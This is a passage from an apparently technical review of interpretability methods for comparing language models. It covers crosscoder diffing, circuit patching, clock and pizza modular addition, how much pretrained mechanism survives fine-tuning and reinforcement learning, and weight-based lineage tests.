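The researchers tested each of the two political latents on 30 prompts and found almost no effect in the other model. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences, but the copyright latent was new to them, which counts in the method's favour.

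Jiralerspong and Bricken chose these cases from latents they had filtered for potentially worrying descriptions before testing, and they say that most of the reserved latents don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results again depend on the seed. In three crosscoder training runs, each with a different seed, the Chinese Communist Party latent appeared every time but the American exceptionalism latent only twice. A developer who trained one crosscoder and found no latent for flattery in the successor therefore couldn't conclude much.

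Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" narrowly. They claim only that Qwen has a direction representing the Chinese Communist Party's positions, that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that it affects what Qwen writes. Llama certainly contains information about those positions too.

### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Architecture alone might change which features a model learns. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small MLPs, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses its whole MLP for every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. They then trained crosscoders on the third layer.

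An ordinary crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. That doesn't seem to follow, because separately trained models would usually represent even an identical concept in unrelated directions.

For their main result, they forced some latents to have the same direction in both models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done for a model and its fine-tuned version. The new crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 for the dense model only, and 910 for the mixture of experts only. Some of the shared latents that were free to differ pointed in almost exactly opposite directions in the two models.

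The forced latents could cause these opposite directions. Suppose a concept points along $(1, 0)$ in one model and $(0, 1)$ in the other. A latent with a single direction for both can do no better than the average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves an error of $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the first model and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the second. A free latent that corrects these errors has directions of equal length, so it counts as perfectly shared, but the cosine between them is −1. The opposite directions would then be a side effect of tying coordinates that never corresponded, and wouldn't mean that the models use a concept in opposite ways. Chaudhari and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

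The counts are also uncertain because they depend on where the researchers set the cutoffs. The relative decoder norm didn't separate the latents into the three clear groups it usually produces for a base model and its assistant. The researchers counted a latent as exclusive to one model if this norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, which allows its direction in the other model to be up to 60% as long. Minder and colleagues' stricter cutoff allowed only 20%. Many of the 4,136 latents counted as exclusive may therefore stand for something that both models represent, one more strongly than the other.

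## Same circuits: comparing computations by intervention

A feature can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. Suppose two models both represent the language of a user's message. One uses this feature to choose the language of its reply, while the other does not use it and continues in the language of the last few words. Their activations match, and usually their replies do too. To tell the models apart, we change the feature and see whether the reply changes.

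A high similarity score can also come from a small part of a network. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum. We can then infer little from the score about what the other 95% compute.

### Finding the components that matter

Circuit researchers therefore intervene on a model while it runs. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, illustrate with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Activation patching finds the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and MLPs that this answer depends on:

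1. Run the model on the sentence and record how far the output score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John". Save every component's activation.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. If Mary's lead shrinks, the component carries information that affects the answer.

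In ablation, a cruder method, researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measure how much accuracy drops. Removing almost any component can lower accuracy somewhat, so they compare the drop with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

To check a whole circuit, they corrupt everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

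$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct answer in the full model ($G$), with only the circuit intact ($C$), or with everything corrupted ($\varnothing$). If these leads are 4, 2.4 and −4, the faithfulness is $6.4/8 = 0.8$. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the connections between components.

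### Three grades of sameness

Two models can have the same circuit in a stricter or a looser sense:

- They can use the same components, such as head 6 of layer 4 in both. Researchers test this with the Jaccard similarity of the two circuits' components, which works as it does for sets of neighbours. It only makes sense if the models share a numbering, as two checkpoints of one training run do, or usually a model before and after fine-tuning.
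- They can use different components in the same roles. A name-mover head, for example, attends to the correct name and copies it to the output. Researchers test for a role by checking where a head attends, what it writes, and whether removing it hurts performance.
- They can carry out the same abstract algorithm, even if no component of one has a close counterpart in the other. Researchers write the algorithm down as steps with intermediate variables and test whether each variable corresponds to something inside the model.

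An interchange intervention tests whether a model implements a given algorithm. One algorithm for IOI is to find the repeated name and output the other one. The repeated name is the algorithm's intermediate variable, and its value is "John" in the original sentence and "Mary" in the corrupted one. If we set it to "Mary" while the algorithm processes the original sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". If the model implements this algorithm, copying the corresponding activations from the corrupted run into the original run should make the model output "John" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

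### Heads change, roles persist

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. Late in training, the main successor head also lost its role to a head six layers later. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

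They then reconstructed the model's IOI circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect a repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-movers away from that name, and the name-movers copy the other one. Copy-suppression heads separately lower the repeated name's score.

To check whether this arrangement held at earlier checkpoints, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one group of components passes to another. If cutting the S-inhibition heads' connections to the name-movers lowers Mary's lead by 3, and cutting everything that feeds the name-movers lowers it by 4, the S-inhibition heads score 75% for this step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed roughly constant and were generally above 50% at every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest of these models differed slightly because it had no duplicate-token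 heads, one of the two kinds of head that detect the repetition.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists while its components change. Their test covers roles and the connections between them, so it supports the middle grade most directly. They warn that the result may not extend to other model families or to harder tasks that allow more solutions.

### Different families, different circuits?

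The evidence across families is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion parameters per token. All three gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts. Xu picked out heads by where they attend, removed each group, and measured the change in how often the correct name was the model's top prediction, in percentage points:

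| Model | Previous-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE | +26 | +1 | −18 |

A different group matters most in each model. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had both the same main cause and a similar effect size.

This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues even for Pythia, where they found that name-movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for most of the performance. How the heads were selected may explain part of the conflict. Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if removing it hurt performance, while Xu ranked heads by attention and removed the top five. When Xu removed the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's average lead for the correct name fell from 4.00 to −0.47. This suggests that the late heads matter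 and that one group may compensate for the loss of the other.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. Removing S-inhibition heads hardly changed OLMoE's top prediction but cut the lead from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is also puzzling, because the model ranked the correct name higher only 57% of the time, even though Wang and colleagues originally found the IOI circuit in it. I would want a replication of this single-author preprint before concluding that the three families solve the task differently.

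Other comparisons find the same roles across models, but in different proportions or places. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads into the same three roles in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but the models differ in how much they draw on the stated facts or on the question. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) finds that heads with particular reasoning functions are arranged more similarly within a model family than between families. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), the heads that many tasks share are in early layers of GPT-2 small but in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M. Removing these heads from Pythia-160M did no more damage than removing random heads.

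### How much of the difference comes from the method

Two circuits can differ because the models differ or because the search for the circuits was unreliable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested two fast approximations to patching on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For the same model and task, the circuits found by the two methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. A developer who used one method on the predecessor and the other on the successor would therefore find a large difference even if nothing had changed between the models.

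Even when one method is used throughout, overlap between circuits can be hard to interpret. With that method, removing the circuit for a task reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing circuits for other tasks, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Two models could therefore share most of a "refusal circuit" simply because they share general-purpose parts. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its important neurons with the circuit for the whole task, so there was little stable structure to compare.

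A task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of examples within a task and found a circuit for each variant. Each circuit worked on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first items and 0.27 on eighth items.

High faithfulness doesn't rule out such a mixture. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of addition and list-recall examples. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on recall. A comparison of two models' circuits therefore has to use the same kinds of examples in the same proportions, and it should preferably treat each kind separately.

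### Two ways to add

Two models may solve even a task as simple as modular addition in different ways. Modular addition keeps only the remainder, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy and typically arranged the numbers in circles, but they seemed to combine the numbers differently.

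For example, to add 1 and 3 modulo 12, we place each number $n$ at its clock angle of $30n$ degrees, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. The number 1 is at 30 degrees, or $(0.866, 0.5)$, and 3 is at 90 degrees, or $(0, 1)$.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$x=0.866\cdot 0-0.5\cdot 1=-0.5,\qquad y=0.866\cdot 1+0.5\cdot 0=0.866.$$

This point is at 120 degrees, the position of 4.

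The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives $(0.433, 0.75)$. This point lies inside the circle at 60 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. A simple version gives 117 degrees, and the nearest number is again 4. Attention can do the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs, while ordinary MLP neurons can compute absolute values.

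With $w$ as the angle per step, the idealised output scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on the difference between the two inputs. The table shows the score for the correct answer, 4, in four sums:

| Sum modulo 12 | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
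|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 11 and 5 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre. The same is true of every opposite pair, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish one such pair from another. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

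Zhong and colleagues turned the pattern in the table into a measurement, distance irrelevance:

$$q=\frac{\text{average spread of correct scores among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread of correct scores among all pairs}}.$$

If the difference explains nearly all the variation, $q$ is close to 0. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. They also compared the effects of nudging each input's vector. Only the sum of the two vectors matters in the pizza algorithm, so both nudges should have the same effect. The cosine similarity between the effects was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

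### One algorithm after all?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They downloaded a network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had released, and grouped the MLP neurons by the circle they responded to. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same filled disc, as we would expect from averaging. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

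That conclusion seems premature to me. The disc is evidence about geometry, which can be the same in networks that compute differently, and Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish the two kinds of network. But the result makes it plausible that the networks differ in degree, with both relying on something like the pizza algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, unite them differently, by comparing the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the groups until one candidate stands out. Clock and pizza are then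 two ways to narrow the candidates.

So the networks may use the same algorithm at the level of "combine several partial clues", but different algorithms to compute each clue.

### Many explanations for one network

A more serious problem is that incompatible descriptions at the same level can fit a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a failure of identifiability, a statistical term for whether data determine a unique answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

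The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places where the network might implement them, and found 159 perfect matches under interchange interventions, including matches for both algorithms.

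The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Large language models may behave differently from these tiny networks, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask for evidence that the problem disappears with size.

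Two models can therefore pass the same test and still compute differently. Both might match the first XOR algorithm perfectly, while only one also matches the second.

The natural response is to test circuits with stricter interventions. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may be only one of several that the full network uses. If changing a neuron outside the circuit changes the full network's answer, the circuit can't be the whole explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a model's internal states and give a causal justification for anything it omits. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Training the network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, but still left more than one.

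An intervention can narrow down which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues studied a clock network and a pizza network that couldn't be distinguished by their accuracy on the original task. When the researchers left only one circle in the number vectors, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected if it used the pizza algorithm. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles left, the pizza network got 91.4% right and the clock network 100%.

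Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and how to change it. A developer could go further and compare the two models' responses to matched interventions without deciding which algorithm either one uses. The developer would then not have to choose among 910,000 interpretations, but would still have to decide which parts of the two models correspond.

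### The price of a direct test

Circuit comparison comes closest of these methods to testing mechanism, because we change the computation and observe the result. It also takes a lot of compute. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and Qwen3 4B has 1,188 heads and MLPs, or hundreds of thousands of components if we count neurons. Even with a fast approximation, Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the compute required.

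The human work may be the tighter limit. Every task needs pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant respect, and an answer that researchers can score, usually from a single token. A task whose answer is "John" or "Mary" meets these conditions easily. Such pairs are much harder to write for tact, or for honesty when the truth is unwelcome.

The developer could start with a narrow test, such as pairs of requests in which changing one word switches the model between helping and refusing, and score the first word of the reply. If the predecessor and the successor passed the same strict interventions, this would be good evidence that they make that choice in the same way for that kind of request. Circuits transferred poorly between variants of a task in Rai and colleagues' experiments, so the developer would have to test again for requests with a different structure, and separately for every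 other trait.

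## How much of the pretrained mechanism survives fine-tuning

A successor may start from its predecessor's weights, or both may start from the same pretrained model. Researchers who study such pairs often claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses the mechanisms that pretraining built, and changes how strongly or on which inputs the model uses them. On this view, fine-tuning may add parts, but it doesn't usually delete an old mechanism or build a new one from nothing. If the claim is right, an ability that seems to have vanished should return after very little training, and a circuit from the pretrained model should still work in the fine-tuned one.

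### An old ability under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested the first prediction on models whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled programs into some transformers and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a given letter in a string, and the letter was almost always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a.

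The model could succeed on those strings by learning to count b's, or by counting a's as before and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call the second solution a wrapper. The fine-tuned model then computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old ability to count a's and $g$ adds 1. For a string with four a's and five b's, both solutions give 5. For a string with four a's and two b's, the wrapper still gives 5, but counting b's gives 2.

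The model seems to have learned the wrapper, since it did well only on strings with the extra b. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old count and damaged the new one. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

Jain and colleagues then trained the models on the old task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If pretraining had included plenty of b's, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps, although the fine-tuning had lasted 10,000. In the wrapper case, the ability took about 3,000 steps to return. A control model that started from a different pretrained ability needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the advantage over the control was much smaller in the wrapper case.

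They found a similar pattern in small language models that write simple stories. One kind of fine-tuning against plot twists reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

These results depend on fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, as is common in practice. In the compiled models, a higher rate changed what the attention heads attended to, provided the strings offered no shortcut.

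### Patching activations from one model into another

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction on LLaMA-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B, then ran only these heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing every other head's output with its average.

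| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Old circuit's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small add-on weights only | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy, and random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. In the two arithmetic models, the original circuit alone did better than the full LLaMA-7B.

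The heads also kept their roles. Some detect where in the list the queried box appears, others pass this position on, and the last group fetches the object at that position. To check this, the researchers copied the position heads' activations from a prompt whose answer was third in the list into a run on another prompt. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. The same heads had this effect in all four models.

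Arithmetic training had nonetheless made the models better at tracking boxes. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run LLaMA-7B on the same prompt.
3. During that run, replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
4. Measure accuracy over many prompts. If it rises from 66% towards 82%, those heads' outputs carry some of the improvement.

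This method uses two models and one input, unlike ordinary patching. It needs no trained stitch, like Minder and colleagues' experiment on Gemma. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially.

The patch in the first result shows that LLaMA-7B can use Goat-7B's activations, but not that fine-tuning improved the fetching step in particular. The fetching heads come last, so their saved outputs already reflect any improvement in the earlier heads.

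When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including all or nearly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same roles as the old ones, so the mechanism survived if judged by roles, even though the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets of heads is only about 0.41.

### When fine-tuning can't change a mechanism, and when it must

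If fine-tuning preserves pretrained mechanisms, it can also preserve the bad ones. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). They count two models as mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as a new background. This definition is looser than requiring a shared circuit, because two models could ignore the background by different computations.

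The researchers trained networks on small photographs in ten classes. In 60% of the photographs, the position of a small added box indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate with their own method.

| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
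| Box in the right place | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right place, photograph from another class | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could classify photographs without boxes, but it still relied on the box when one was present. This is expected because the fine-tuning data had no boxes, so relying on them never increased the network's loss.

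Lubana and colleagues relate this to the path between the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+t\,\theta_{\text{new}}, \qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The researchers conjecture that if the loss rises along this line, even after reordering neurons to match, the models must rely on different mechanisms. Low loss along the line doesn't prove that the mechanisms are similar, though they usually were in the researchers' experiments. Their fine-tuning method is designed to create such a rise, and it also brings each class's average activations on inputs with boxes closer to its average on inputs without them.

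Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism when the learning rate was high, but a high rate can also destroy useful features. It also changed the mechanism, even at a low learning rate, when every photograph in pretraining had a box. Those networks had learned to ignore the photographs completely, so they had no mechanism to reuse when the boxes were absent and had to learn a new one.

The first pattern should worry developers because if a predecessor's refusals depend on swear words, fine-tuning the successor on polite conversations may not remove that dependence.

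### Rewiring for tasks the model could not do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for using tasks on which pretrained models already did well. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic that the models mostly got wrong. Full fine-tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums and differences up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

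At each checkpoint they used a fast approximation to patching to find the 5% of connections that mattered most. They measured change as

$$\Delta_S=\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\Delta s_{t\to t+1}}{S_0},$$

where $\Delta s_{t\to t+1}$ is the number of components, or of connections, that enter or leave the circuit between two checkpoints, and $S_0$ is the number in the original circuit. The rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components on the three tasks they highlight. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by reconnecting existing components.

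Part of this gap may come from how changes are counted. A component can lose 19 of its 20 connections and still belong to the circuit. A connection near the 5% cutoff may also drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, which counts as two changes. The formula doesn't subtract the changes that repeating the search on the same model would produce.

A second experiment suggests that the changes aren't just noise. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most. The model scored 82.7% on sums and differences up to 300, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the same number of extra weights. The advantage was 10.5 percentage points for sequences but only 0.5 for multiplication and division.

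The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. LLaMA-7B could already track boxes well above chance, and its descendants weren't fine-tuned on that task, so rebuilding the circuit would have done little to lower their training loss. Wang and colleagues started with models that were poor at arithmetic and fine-tuned them on the task they then analysed. In Lubana and colleagues' two cases, fine-tuning likewise kept a mechanism that still worked and built a new one when there was nothing to reuse.

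The studies also differ in what they tested. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still works, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a new search finds the same circuit. A circuit that grows from 72 to 175 heads can do fairly well on the first test, but under Wang and colleagues' formula that growth, treated as a single step, would be a change of about 140%.

Character training probably resembles the box task more than the arithmetic, because pretraining data includes text by people with all kinds of temperaments. This is a guess, and none of these experiments tested it.

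### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning (RL), now a key stage in training models to reason, a model usually generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained with RL for over 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

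The changed weights were spread over nearly all the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs and allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same models.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.5 can't rise by less than about 0.004, so an update of 0.001 leaves the stored value unchanged. A weight of 0.0005 can change by as little as about 0.000004, but Mukherjee and colleagues counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change.

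*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with a tolerance that scales with the weight, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL still left more weights unchanged, though the range was wider than in the earlier count. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when the learning rate was raised, because updates that had been too small to store became large enough to store.

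Longer training also changes more of the weights. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, three runs on mathematics or code left 46% to 54% of the weights unchanged, while a run of over 3,000 steps on varied tasks left 38% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the unchanged share falls as RL continues.

These counts are weak evidence about mechanisms. Jain and colleagues switched a model from one task to another by removing a few neurons, so a small change can have a large effect. The location of the changes also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Separate RL runs from one model tended to change the same weights, but this overlap vanished when Zhu and colleagues first rotated the weights in a way that preserved the model's function. A more relevant finding is that RL mostly preserved the main directions of the weight matrices, whereas supervised fine-tuning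 rotated them more.

### Circuits after reasoning training

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits directly by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and comparing the attention heads it used before and after. The model kept about 68% of its original circuit after RL and 52% after supervised fine-tuning, even though RL moved its output probabilities further from the original model's.

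Chance accounts for much of this overlap, because the circuits were so large. The original model's circuit had 297 heads (51.6% of the total), compared with 296 after RL and 265 after supervised fine-tuning. Randomly chosen sets of those last two sizes would contain about 51% and 46% of the original heads. The overlap was therefore 17 percentage points above chance after RL and only 6 after supervised fine-tuning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also ran a separate search for each model, so some of the lost heads may be due to differences between searches rather than to training.

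*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) also found smaller changes after RL. When a model learned to reason by distillation, about two-thirds of the heads in its original circuit and all of the MLPs stayed active, and the circuit gained many new heads. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning also steadily added heads. RL added only a few heads at a time, and many of them later dropped out.

It isn't clear that the new heads do the reasoning. Removing a handful of them from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem in 30. Doing the same to the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting the openings of the models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". Some of the new heads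 may therefore produce the style of a reasoning model's answers rather than the reasoning.

Other evidence suggests that RL often makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's default answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and about 24% of its individual attempts were correct. However, in another run where accuracy seemed to have levelled off, 2,000 more steps raised it from 30% to 41%, so short experiments may understate what RL can add.

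*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned noughts and crosses through RL. Training neither added nor removed information about the concepts tested, but it changed which features dominated the middle layers. The study tested only seven possible abstractions, so the models may have learned others.

These circuit comparisons cover models of up to about 7 billion parameters, which is below frontier scale. None covers long agentic training, in which a model learns to complete tasks with tools over many steps. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes from a much larger model, but it is based on counting weights and doesn't identify any mechanisms. It is not yet known whether pretrained mechanisms survive heavy training of this kind.

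### The score to expect between relatives

If fine-tuning preserves most mechanisms, two models from the same pretraining run should score high on nearly any measure of internal similarity, whether or not they share a character. Suppose 99 of 100 successors that kept their predecessor's character have a CKA above 0.95 with the predecessor, and 90 of 100 that lost it do too. A score above 0.95 then raises the odds that the character survived by a factor of only 1.1. A low score would be more informative, because it would be unusual for models from the same pretraining run.

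The developer should therefore look at the small part that fine-tuning changed, such as the few latents that a crosscoder finds only in the chat model. Suppose that on some prompt the shared pretrained model has an activation of $(10, 0)$, the predecessor has $(10, 1)$ and the successor has $(10, -1)$. The cosine similarity between the predecessor's and successor's activations is 0.98, but subtracting the pretrained model's activation from each leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose cosine similarity is −1. Fine-tuning changed the two models in opposite directions, and the first similarity is high only because both inherited the same large component.

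Even these changes will have something in common because the models share a starting point. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one set of attention weights, the changed positions had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. So a successor's changes should resemble its predecessor's more than they resemble those of models fine-tuned from the same weights for unrelated purposes. If they don't, the resemblance may come entirely from the pretrained model.

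## Shared ancestry: what weights reveal about lineage

A fine-tuned model resembles its parent on most internal measures because its training started from the parent's weights. Lineage tests check whether one model's weights derive from another's through further training, merging or compression.

The developer in the opening case knows how the successor was made, but outsiders often don't. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, hosts about 2.9 million of them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of its models had no documented parent.

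### Why related weights stay close

Pretraining starts from random weights, and two long lists of independent random numbers are almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for lists of length $N$, or 0.00025 for two matrices with 16 million weights each. Separate training runs change the weights a great deal, but nothing makes corresponding entries agree, because the neurons can end up in any order.

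Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually takes small steps. If it moves the weights by 10% of their length, in a direction perpendicular to the original, the cosine between the new and original weights is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.995. According to *HuRef*, the direction of the weights barely changes once pretraining has converged, even through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a cosine of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

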